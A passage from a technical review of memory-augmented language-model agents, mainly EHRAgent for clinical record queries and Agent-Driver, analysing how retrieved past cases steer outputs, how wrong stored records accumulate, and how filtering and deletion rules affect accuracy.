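Other software now runs the program and returns the result, O(t). If the program has crashed, the result includes the type of error and its location. A second prompt gives a language model the question, the code and the error, and asks for the most likely cause. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining faulty code aloud to a toy duck. The explanation goes back to the model, which writes a new version:

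C(t+1) = LLM(DEBUG(O(t)))

In one comparison, a mismatch between uppercase and lowercase letters caused the error. EHRAgent found the mismatch, while AutoGen, a general framework for building agents, passed the raw error message back to its model, which only made small changes to the search terms. The loop ends when the model marks its answer as final or after ten steps.

The debugging prompt handles only errors that the computer reports, so it won't catch a program that counts rows in the wrong table but runs without an error.

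### What the memory adds

With a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as its base model, EHRAgent answered 58.97% of the MIMIC-III questions correctly, 53.10% of the eICU questions and 69.70% of the TREQS questions. The best of nine other methods on each set reached 39.05%, 40.69% and 40.10%. Each MIMIC-III question took about 53 seconds on average and cost about $0.60. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests in which Shi and colleagues removed one part at a time still show what each part was for. On MIMIC-III they found:

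| Version | Correct answers | Programs or plans that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 58.97% | 85.86% |
| No memory | 51.73% | 83.42% |
| No explanation of errors | 42.86% | 77.19% |
| No notes on the tables | 33.66% | 69.22% |
| No interactive coding | 24.55% | 62.14% |

In the last row, the agent kept its memory and table notes but wrote its plan as a list of steps in English. The large drop means that most of the agent's ability came from writing and repairing code. On eICU, however, removing the table notes lowered performance the most, to 30.17%, while removing interactive coding lowered it to 44.31%.

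Memory added about seven points on both sets, less than any other part in the table. It still contributed more than the retrieved scene did in Agent-Driver, perhaps because EHRAgent's base model, like DiLu's, was not fine-tuned for the task.

### Programs that run and give wrong answers

The right-hand column above shows the completion rate, the share of questions for which the agent produced a plan that ran to the end, whether or not the answer was right. For the full agent on MIMIC-III, the completion rate is 26.89 percentage points higher than the success rate, so the program ran but gave a wrong answer on 156 of the 580 questions. Those were nearly a third of the answers the agent delivered. On eICU, 42% of the delivered answers were wrong.

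An error message delays a clinician, but a wrong count is worse because it looks exactly like a right one and may affect a diagnosis. Shi and colleagues write that in clinical settings it is generally better to admit failure than to give an incorrect answer. Checking by hand, they found a program that calculated the cost of one hospital visit but selected rows by patient instead of by admission. Another kind of mistake was using today's date instead of the date on the database's own clock.

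Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised the agent's accuracy on the MIMIC-III questions by almost 25 points, but its completion rate by only seven. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent completed 78.80% of the questions but got only 34.31% right, so whether code runs is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

This matters for the memory bank, because somebody or something has to decide which programs count as successes. In the main experiment the benchmark's own answers settled the matter. A hospital asking new questions has no such answer key, so Shi and colleagues also tried storing every program that ran:

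| What the agent stores | Correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.73% | 31.69% |
| Every program that ran | 53.24% | 36.81% |
| Only programs with right answers | 58.97% | 26.89% |

The results were least encouraging with unfiltered memory, the most realistic version of the experiment. The gain from memory shrank from seven points to one and a half, and wrong answers became more common than with no memory. The paper concludes that unfiltered memory still beats having none, which is true on average, but on the hardest group of questions the agent got 34.48% right with unfiltered memory and 42.74% with none.

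### When an agent should decline to answer

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, put a price on wrong answers. They used a score from earlier work that gives one point for a correct answer, or for declining a question that the database can't answer. It gives nothing for declining an answerable question and takes away λ points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, delivering it is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average. That is at least zero when

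p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (λ = 1), the agent should answer whenever it is at least 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that threshold rises to 90%.

Applying the same score to EHRAgent's MIMIC-III results gives 0.59 − 0.27λ per question, which is negative when λ is above about 2.2. If a hospital considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good, an agent that never answers would score higher than EHRAgent.

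Song and colleagues tested five models on EHRSQL questions about MIMIC-III. The strongest was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 46% of the answers it gave were wrong. It also answered a third of the questions that could not be answered from the database. In one example, the agent pooled all the patient's past admissions when it was supposed to look only at the current hospital stay.

Their remedy, Sentinel, consists of two small text classifiers that read the agent's log, including its queries and the database's replies. One estimates whether the question is answerable, and the other estimates whether the answer will be right. With λ = 1, Sentinel reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raised accuracy on those answers from 54% to 69%. With λ = 4 or 9, it allowed few answers or none because no model was reliable enough. The agent retrieves no past cases. Sentinel learns from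 thousands of past runs, but it uses them only to judge the agent's work and never gives them to the agent as examples.

### Harder questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks are closer to how people use hospital data. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a user who asks vague questions or changes goals midway, so the agent must clarify the request before it writes SQL. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) uses records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data between systems.

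*EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the new tests. It uses all of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, with 365,000 patients, 31 tables and more than 500 million records. Its reference SQL queries average about 32 structural parts, such as joins and conditions, compared with 11 for the MIMIC-III questions in EHRSQL. An agent receives the question, a description of the tables and a tool for running code, and has up to 50 turns but no bank of past cases.

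Averaged over six kinds of question, the success rates included these:

| Model | One patient | Groups of patients | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 40% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 85% | 45% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 is older than the models that drove the car around the cones, so these are not the best results possible today. They are still much better than GPT-4o's, especially on questions about a single patient. Questions about groups of patients remain much harder. Faulty questions probably explain little of the difficulty. Human reviewers examined 500 of the 954 tasks that four commercial model set-ups had all failed, and judged 95% of them valid.

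The typical failure is still a program that runs and gives a wrong answer. One task was to count patients whose first hospital stay included a certain diagnosis and laboratory test, and whose second stay included a microbiology test. For each patient, the agent instead used the earliest stay that met the conditions, even if it was their fifth. The query ran without errors and returned 771, but the right answer was 250.

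Agents also make mistakes when looking up medical codes. MIMIC-IV stores the diagnosis code 250.00 as 25000, so a search for the usual written form can miss it. Qiao and colleagues attributed 29% of Kimi-K2.5's failures and 32% of GPT-4.1's to code lookup mistakes. Results also varied between runs, with the strong models succeeding about 62% of the time on a single attempt but completing fewer than 53% of tasks correctly on all four attempts.

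Past successes also helped here when they were used for training instead of retrieval. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 6,000 successful runs by Kimi-K2.5, and Qwen3-32B's score rose from 36% to 55%. The gain may not carry over to another hospital's database, since the training and test questions came from the same source.

An agent can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) tests agents on matched patient charts in the FHIR format. Extra guidance raised the agents' success under strict scoring but made them worse at recognising when a chart held too little evidence for an answer. The paper attributes this to failed retrieval, which can mask errors of interpretation. An agent that never finds the relevant data may correctly report that the evidence is insufficient without having interpreted that data.

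### Later agents that keep experience

Some newer record agents do retrieve past cases. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent harder tasks than looking up facts, such as searching a patient's raw record and then predicting the diagnoses or prescriptions. Its method, RetroSum, periodically rereads the full history of the agent's actions and updates a summary. It also searches a memory bank for patients whose recent medical events resemble the current patient's.

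Each entry in the bank holds two pieces of advice, one on how to search the record and one on what to keep in the summary. A language model writes the advice after comparing a practice run with the correct answer. EHRAgent stores whole programs instead of distilled lessons, but its bank also depends on known correct answers.

Liao and colleagues scored the agent with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing items and wrong ones:

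| Base model | RetroSum without past experience | With past experience |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.261 | 0.288 |

Past experience helped every model, though the scores remain low. It helped least when the new cases differed most from the old ones. On MIMIC-III, which organises its tables differently from MIMIC-IV, Qwen3-30B improved only from 0.151 to 0.155. ReasoningBank, the general-purpose store of lessons that did well on web tasks, raised the 80-billion-parameter model's score from 0.180 with plain ReAct to 0.234, but lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 0.159 to 0.140. A weaker model may write worse lessons or use them less well.

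The paper's comparison of earlier systems wrongly lists EHRAgent as accumulating no experience, when one of EHRAgent's four main parts is a store of past programs.

*GSEM* (2026), which also retrieves past experience for clinical reasoning, argues that earlier memory systems do little to represent when an experience applies and when two experiences conflict. The pH question is a mild example of the first problem, because the retrieved programs applied to counting but not to laboratory tests. In *FedEHR-Agents* (2026), an agent at each hospital keeps its earlier code, logs and evaluation results and reuses what worked, but it builds predictive models from the records rather than answering clinicians' questions.

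### Assistants in use in hospitals

Most of the record assistants that hospitals have adopted are simpler. Stanford's ChatEHR, which Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, loads one patient's record into the prompt and lets a clinician ask about it. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it into parts, processes them in parallel and combines the results. ChatEHR retrieves no past cases. Its standing instructions limit the model to that patient's notes, so an example from someone else's chart would conflict with them.

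Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, after a pilot with 150 users. In roughly the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions. Most requests were for summaries or for facts about one patient, such as whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy. Such requests don't require a program that combines a dozen tables, which may be why the tool doesn't need a library of solved examples.

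Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries by having another language model compare them with the chart. They estimated that a summary contained, on average, 0.73 statements with no support in the record (hallucinations) and 1.60 statements that contradict it (inaccuracies). Half of the summaries had at most one such error. Common errors during the pilot were confusing the order of events, mixing up numbers and attributing actions to the wrong person. Stanford tells users to check the output before relying on it, but Shah and colleagues worry that people will check less as they get used to the tool. Only about 5% of users send feedback.

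The ChatEHR platform also runs seven fixed tasks over many patients' records, such as screening for surgical infections. Where clinicians record whether they agree with a result, Stanford adds their verdicts to a set of test cases for that task. It uses these expert-judged cases to measure the system but does not put them in the prompt.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations in five months. It retrieves clinical documents and medical literature as well as the patient's data. This is ordinary document search, and the assistant keeps no store of its own past work.

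Both hospitals built their own tools, but many others will get theirs from Epic, the leading supplier of record software in the United States. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* reports that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, a figure that covers note-writing and other functions as well as search. Its assistant for clinicians, Art, answers questions using one patient's chart, including notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. In March 2026 Epic began a pilot at Tampa General Hospital in which doctors can ask such questions aloud, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). None of these accounts mentions a search for similar past cases.

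Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, still in testing in January 2026, likewise searches a single patient's chart and links each answer to its sources so the clinician can check it. Users can save a prompt that worked and share it with colleagues. These saved prompts are also a kind of memory of past successes, but a person decides what to keep and when to reuse it.

The tools are also gaining access to more than the chart. In September 2026, OpenAI let clinicians query patient records and public clinical data through ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A month later, Epic launched a feature that lets its agents read information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. *Agentic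 AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, notes that agents connected to health records may influence clinical decisions even if they place no orders.

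## How a past case is chosen and why the agent copies it

EHRAgent found its four counting programs for the pH question by comparing spelling. Agent-Driver finds past scenes by comparing numbers that describe the car's motion, and many other agents compare embeddings. Any of these methods can rank an unhelpful record above a helpful one, and the base model tends to imitate whatever records it receives.

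### Counting edits between questions

Shi and colleagues compared questions by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. They took the examples from the K past questions with the smallest distances to the new one.

Turning "last" into "first" takes three edits: replace the l with f, replace the a with i, and insert an r. Suppose a clinician asks, "What was the last dose of heparin given to patient 27183?" and the memory bank holds these three questions:

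| Past question | Edits | Would its program work? |
|---|---|---|
| What was the first dose of heparin given to patient 27183? | 3 | No, it selects the earliest dose |
| What was the last dose of heparin given to patient 60594? | 5 | Yes, with the patient number changed |
| What was the most recent dose of heparin given to patient 27183? | 9 | Yes |

The one misleading program ranks first, so with K = 1 the model would see only that program. With K = 4, the agent would retrieve all three programs, and the model would also see the two sound examples.

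Changing the patient number takes more edits than changing "last" to "first", even though the number doesn't affect the kind of program needed. Adding detail to a question also makes it a worse match, since twenty extra characters put it at least twenty edits away.

Edit distance works better when questions come from templates, because questions that need the same kind of program then share most of their characters. This is probably why the pH question matched four other "count the number of times" questions. Edit distance would work less well for clinicians who phrase questions in their own way.

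### Comparing embeddings

When Xiong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, they replaced edit distance with the cosine similarity of embeddings from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI encoder. Such encoders are trained on large amounts of text to give similar embeddings to phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "last" and "most recent", so the third question in the table should rank higher.

The first-dose question will probably also score high, because it concerns the same drug and patient and differs by only one word. Cosine similarity reduces the comparison of two sentences to a single number and gives no special weight to the word that determines which table row the program should select.

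*ExpWeaver* represents and searches past experiences using the agent's own hidden states instead of a separate encoder. Hidden states are the numbers that the agent's language model computes internally while processing text. The aim is to connect retrieval more closely to generation and to avoid the long prompts that result from pasting in past cases as text.

### Comparing the motion of the car

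Agent-Driver's first search uses no text at all. Mao and colleagues describe each scene by a row of numbers in three blocks: the car's current state e, its goal g and its recent path h. If Q is the row for the new scene and K is a table with one row for each past scene, the scores are

S = QΛKᵀ

where Λ holds a weight for each block. (This K is a table, unlike the K that counts retrieved records.) For a single past scene i, the formula becomes

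S(i) = λe (e · e(i)) + λg (g · g(i)) + λh (h · h(i))

The language model then picks one of the three highest-scoring scenes from their text descriptions.

None of the three blocks includes information about other road users. If a car approaches a crossing at a steady speed, its row of numbers is the same whether the crossing is empty or a pedestrian is stepping onto it. The language model can take the pedestrian into account at the second stage, because the descriptions include detected objects. But it can only choose among the three scenes it receives, so if the road is clear in all of them, it has to pick a scene with a clear road. In the one-step version that Xiong and colleagues tested, retrieval does not compare the surroundings at all.

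Another problem is that the printed formula uses a plain product, which grows with the size of the numbers, so a faster past scene can outscore one identical to the current scene. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, a past scene at 5 scores 5 × 5 = 25 on speed, while one at 15 scores 5 × 15 = 75. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing by the magnitudes of both lists of numbers.

The working system may well have avoided it too. In two examples, Mao and colleagues print similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.45, which appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiong and colleagues, who followed the original method, describe the score as exp(−d), where d is the distance between the two rows of numbers. Ignoring the weights, this formula gives two equal speeds a score of 1, and speeds of 5 and 15 a score of about 0.00005.

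KEPT, a later driving system, includes the surroundings in its first search. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Breakthrough AI system helps self-driving cars remember the road*, KEPT turns driving clips into embeddings and groups them into clusters. For a new scene, it picks a nearby cluster and searches there for the closest matches. A lookup took 0.014 milliseconds on average, so searching a large collection need not add noticeably to language models' delays.

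### Experience following

Xiong and colleagues wanted to know how closely agents imitate the records they retrieve. Besides EHRAgent and Agent-Driver, they built an agent that examines network traffic from internet-connected devices, such as the rate and size of data packets, and names the likely type of attack from a list of 34. For each new task they measured how similar it was to the retrieved tasks (input similarity) and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output (output similarity). Every agent needed its own measures:

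| Agent | Records retrieved | Comparison of tasks | Comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 4 | Highest cosine similarity between questions | Score from a detector of plagiarised code |
| Agent-Driver | 1 | exp(−d) between rows of numbers | exp(−d²) between paths |
| Network agent | 3 | Average relative difference between traffic features | Similarity of embedded answers |

The relative difference between two values a and b is |a − b| / max(|a|, |b|), so packet rates of 50 and 100 differ by 0.5. For categorical features, the difference is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't.

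In all three agents, the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Agents that kept adding records found closer matches as the bank grew, and their outputs became more similar to those matches. Agent-Driver showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both stronger than GPT-4o-mini. Xiong and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they show it only in plots and give no coefficient.

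Those plots are weaker evidence than they look because they show running averages over the whole test. Two averages that both drift upwards as the bank grows will appear closely related even if the individual cases are only loosely related. The appendix also defines output similarity for Agent-Driver as a comparison between the planned path and the path the human driver took, but the main text describes a comparison with the retrieved record. If the appendix is right, the driving plot measures accuracy instead of copying.

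Similar outputs alone don't show that an agent is copying its records, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. A perfect agent that ignored its memory would also produce similar programs for similar questions. Testing for copying requires changing the records while keeping the tasks the same. Xiong and colleagues did this in a smaller test, adding random noise to the paths in Agent-Driver's starting records. Performance fell rapidly within 500 scenes, even though the agent was adding no new records. This is better evidence that the stored paths influence the planned ones.

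In the two examples that Mao and colleagues print, the planned and retrieved paths ended closer together when the retrieved record scored higher, as experience following predicts. The endpoints were 1.2 metres apart in the scene where the record scored 0.77 and 2.9 metres apart in the scene where it scored 0.45, though two scenes prove little.

Following a record closely is useful if the record is good. When Agent-Driver stored only accurate paths, close matches were associated with high success rates. When its memory bank contained inaccurate paths, the success rate stayed low however close the match was.

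### When a close match is a bad example

Some records match new tasks well but don't help with them. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. They found it while testing a rule that deletes records after repeated poor results. For each EHRAgent question, they took the retrieved record that the agent's program most resembled and checked whether the rule later deleted it. The deleted records had matched the new questions about as well as the surviving ones, but the agent's programs resembled the deleted records much less.

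Their explanation is that these records offered so little guidance that the agent had to rely on its own reasoning. That is plausible, but low output similarity could also mean that the model detected a poor example and correctly departed from it. The measure also misses the more dangerous case in the heparin table, where a model that copies the first-dose program produces code much like the stored code. Input and output similarity are then both high, even though the answer is wrong.

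Even a correct record can mislead in this way. Luo and colleagues note that corrected records may still cause errors when the context shifts slightly, if the agent has not drawn a more general lesson from them. The clearest demonstration comes from mathematics. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. For each test problem, they used embeddings to retrieve closely related problems from a collection of 114,000 and put these in the prompt with high-quality worked solutions.

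All five models, including the largest at 32 billion parameters, did worse with examples than without them. On AIME 2025, a difficult competition for school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

One problem involved choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbours. This rule allows choosing chairs 1 and 2 together, but not chairs 1, 2 and 3. The retrieved solution was for a problem that forbade adjacent pairs, and the model adopted the stricter rule that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent. In other cases, models treated the retrieved problem and the new one as the same and copied intermediate steps almost word for word.

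In the proposed remedy, the model first lists the similarities and differences between the two problems, then works out which techniques carry over, and finally solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on AIME when it answered directly and 48% with this method. For the heparin question, the comparison could help the model detect that "first" has become "last". The method also adds model calls to every task, which would probably be less of a problem in a hospital than in a moving car.

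*ExpGuard* (2026) also adds a check before reuse. For each pair of retrieved experience and new task, it separately estimates the risk that the experience will make the task fail and the risk that it will help an attack succeed. It learns these estimates from matched replays that show what an experience changes. Scoring the pair makes more sense than scoring the record alone, because the first-dose program is a good example when the user wants the first dose.

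### Why examples steer the output

The agent copies a past case partly because of how language models process repeated text. A model's attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns that appeared earlier. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

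As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, this takes two layers. In the first, a head attaches to each word the identity of the word before it, so B now carries a label that reads A. When A comes up again, a head in the next layer finds the position labelled A and copies the word there, which is B. (Models work with tokens, not whole words, but the principle is the same.)

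A retrieved program contains many phrases that induction heads can copy. Suppose a stored program for counting saline prescriptions includes the phrase "load the prescriptions table". When the model writes a new program for the pH question and reaches "load the", an induction head would make "prescriptions" more likely as the next word, although the question needs laboratory results. The notes on the tables make the laboratory table more likely, and the model's choice depends on which influence is stronger.

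The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing induction heads from small models made of attention layers weakens in-context learning. During training, these heads appear suddenly, just as in-context learning improves sharply. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, and switching off the strongest one reduced the models' ability to continue copied sequences. But in the smallest model, switching off the ordinary processing block in the same layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Induction heads therefore help cause copying, but other parts of the model also contribute.

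Agents rarely copy a record word for word, because at least the patient number has usually changed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a related mechanism by which a model copies an operation. Given examples in which every sum is one too large, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, a model can infer the extra step of adding one and answer 7 for 3 + 3. The same ability would let a model pick up a faulty step from a stored program, such as using today's date instead of the database's own clock, and apply it to a different patient.

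The model's existing knowledge weakens the influence of the examples. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gave models worked examples with wrong reasoning or wrong answers. Four or five of them made little difference, but with forty, accuracy fell by about half on questions about dates and on school mathematics.

A few bad records probably do more harm to an agent that retrieves one to four records than a few bad examples do to a model solving school mathematics. A model's training covers school mathematics thoroughly, but not a hospital's table names or the coordinates of a sensible path through a junction. Retrieved records also resemble the task far more than ordinary examples do.

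Examples can overcome even very firm prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on images that contradict what is normally true, such as an object's usual colour or number of parts. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count a probability near zero. Adding sixteen examples raised that probability substantially and hardly changed answers about ordinary images. An agent needs this ability when it works at a hospital that keeps records in an unusual way.

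### Whether stronger models resist bad examples

More capable models still copy mistakes, at least when the mistakes appear to be their own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply, and then asked for a solution. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding. The coding set was harder than usual because it used problems the model had already failed once.

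Across the study, going from one repeated mistake to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Correct examples also narrowed the models' output, since the models tended to reuse the approach they had seen even when others would work. The study's figures don't transfer directly to memory banks, because a mistake in a conversation is about the problem being solved, while a retrieved record is about a similar one. They still suggest that retrieving four records (K = 4) offers little protection when all four share an error.

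Reasoning before answering does not reliably solve the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) started models off with a passage of reasoning written by another model. All of them did worse on mathematics problems when the passage came from a weaker model, and they did better when it came from a stronger one. The models mostly continued from the reasoning they were given, good or bad, without reassessing it.

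More recent models handle doubtful information better when they know it may be wrong. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) asked six models to make numerical predictions from a set of examples and a written description of the task. Four of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came close to a statistical reference when allowed to reason. In trials where the prompt stated that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, models that reasoned relied on it less when the examples contradicted it.

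The examples were the trustworthy part of that experiment, so it doesn't show that the same models would override bad examples. It does suggest that an agent should label each retrieved record's reliability for its base model. EHRAgent's prompt has no such label and presents retrieved programs as examples to learn from.

Irrelevant material does less harm to average scores. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding it to the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points without reasoning and changed it by no more than 0.6 points with reasoning. But these averages hide changes in individual answers, because some flip from right to wrong while others flip from wrong to right. A clinician asking about one patient can therefore get a wrong answer because of irrelevant material, even when average accuracy barely changes.

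For all these risks, retrieved experience often helps recent models a great deal. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents without memory to agents that retrieved raw past runs. They used the household game ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. Success rates on new tasks changed as follows:

| Base model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
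|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% → 41.6% | 33.3% → 45.3% | 9.4% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% → 84.4% | 36.0% → 50.7% | 27.2% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% → 96.0% | 43.3% → 48.0% | 44.2% → 51.7% |

These gains are much larger than the one or two points that raw runs added on WebArena in the ReasoningBank tests. Household chores in ALFWorld closely resemble one another, so a copied plan often works, which may explain the difference.

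One agent improves on raw retrieval by also choosing how to use the past runs it retrieves. It looks up similar past tasks and checks which of four approaches worked best there, giving more weight to more similar and more recent tasks. It can show the old runs unchanged, extract patterns of action from successes, turn successes into a broader plan, or turn failures into warnings. It discards this guidance after the task and keeps only the runs. Average success was higher than with raw runs in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences were small.

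Training can also change how a model responds to what it retrieves. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) includes past runs in the prompt during fine-tuning so that the model learns to use them. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations containing deliberate mistakes. Under misleading prompts, those models did 43 to 60% better than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes.

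## What is written to memory and how mistakes accumulate

An agent that follows its records closely also repeats the mistakes in them. If the agent stores the result, the memory bank holds the mistake twice, and later tasks are more likely to retrieve it. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. It can happen without an attacker if the agent is sometimes wrong and the storage rule accepts its wrong answers.

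### Four rules for adding records

Xiong and colleagues ran EHRAgent, Agent-Driver and their network agent through long series of tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. They compared four rules for what to add to memory. The first kept the starting records (180 for the driving agent, 100 for each of the others) and added nothing. The second stored every finished task. The third let a language model decide what to store. The fourth used software to compare each result with the right answer and stored only those that passed. They call this last rule human evaluation, although the software only simulates a human reviewer who already knows the right answer.

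| What the agent adds | EHRAgent | Agent-Driver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| What a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| What matches the right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

For the driving agent, success means that the planned path stayed within 2.5 metres of the human one on average over three seconds.

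Storing everything did worse than adding nothing, and the gap was clear for the hospital and driving agents. EHRAgent's accuracy was 13%, so at least four-fifths of the roughly 2,400 records in its memory bank must have been wrong by the end. Shi and colleagues had found unfiltered storage slightly better than no memory, but their agent ran on GPT-4, and about three-fifths of the programs it stored were right.

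The language-model filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's score compared with the fixed bank, although it was a very weak filter. It relied on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. It let in about 1,780 new records, but the agent gave only about 750 right answers, so more than half of the new records were wrong. Perhaps its main benefit was to keep out runs that never reached an answer.

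With the same kind of filter, the driving agent scored 37.03%, below the 40.53% it reached with its fixed memory. One reason is that the fixed memory held human paths, so nearly any path the agent added was worse. Another is that the filter and the final score measured different things. The model was prompted to check whether a path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, and to tolerate small deviations. A path can meet all these criteria and still end up several metres from where the human drove, so some of the paths that counted as failures may have been safe.

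To find out how much harm the errors themselves caused, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent a second time under each rule. The agent retrieved the same scenes as before, but with the human's path instead of its own. This version did better from the start. Its lead kept growing when the agent stored everything or used the language-model filter. The lead shrank under the strict rule, and by the end of the run the agent's own paths worked slightly better as examples than the human ones. Xiong and colleagues found this surprising and did not establish the cause.

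### A small model of the build-up

A toy calculation shows why the storage rule matters so much. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the agent retrieves one record at random. After a correct record it errs 20% of the time, and after a wrong one 80% of the time. If w is the share of wrong records in the bank, the chance of an error on the next task is

e = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.2 + 0.6w

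If the agent stores everything, w, the share of records in memory that are wrong, drifts towards the value at which new records are wrong as often as old ones. Solving w = 0.2 + 0.6w gives w = 0.5, so the agent ends up wrong half the time, even though it is wrong only one time in five when it has good examples.

The share of wrong records rises slowly because each new record is a smaller part of the bank than the one before. If the bank starts with 100 correct records, about 30% of it is wrong by 1,000 records and about 42% by 10,000. A short trial could easily end before most of this increase occurs.

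Now add a filter that admits every correct record and a tenth of the wrong ones. The share of wrong records among those admitted is

0.1e / (0.1e + 1 − e)

and setting this equal to w gives a bank that is just under 3% wrong, with errors on about 22% of tasks. A filter that admits half of the wrong records still helps a good deal: the bank settles at 18% wrong, and the agent errs on 31% of tasks.

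The share of wrong records in the bank eventually settles at a level that depends on the ratio between the two admission rates, not on how high they are. A filter that admits half of the correct records and a twentieth of the wrong ones ends at the same 3%, but its bank grows half as fast. A filter that admits correct and wrong records at the same rate ends at 50%, however few it admits.

Unlike this model, real agents retrieve similar records instead of random ones, so their mistakes will tend to cluster. A hospital agent could become almost always wrong about one kind of question, such as costs per admission, while its overall accuracy still looked acceptable.

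### Deleting records

Some bad records will get past any filter, so Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deletion. The first removes records that the agent rarely uses, which for EHRAgent meant any record it had not retrieved in a period of 200 tasks. Once the agent has retrieved a record about five times, the second rule deletes it if the agent's average performance on those tasks was poor. For the driving agent, "poor" meant planned paths more than five metres from the human ones on average.

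They also combined the two deletion rules. The combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so it evidently deleted any record that failed either test. Their printed formula instead multiplies the tests together, which would delete only records that failed both.

The table gives the success rate under each rule, with the final number of records in brackets. The labels "answer key" and "model" show how results were judged, both for adding and for deleting records.

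| Deletion rule | EHRAgent, answer key | EHRAgent, model | Agent-Driver, answer key | Agent-Driver, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.89% (1,012) | 31.35% (1,881) | 50.94% (1,178) | 37.04% (1,161) |
| Rarely used | 39.04% (302) | 30.30% (379) | 50.94% (467) | 36.39% (426) |
| Poor results | 42.65% (784) | 32.04% (1,818) | 51.81% (846) | 34.02% (1,019) |
| Either | 42.88% (248) | 29.52% (377) | 49.81% (323) | 35.63% (372) |

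When the answer key was used to judge results, deleting records based on those results raised EHRAgent's score by four points and kept only a quarter of its records. With a language model as the judge, the same method lowered the driving agent's score by three points and the network agent's by more than seven. A bad judge lets wrong records into memory and later deletes good ones. Removing unused records requires no judge, and it lowered none of the three agents' scores by more than 1.5 points.

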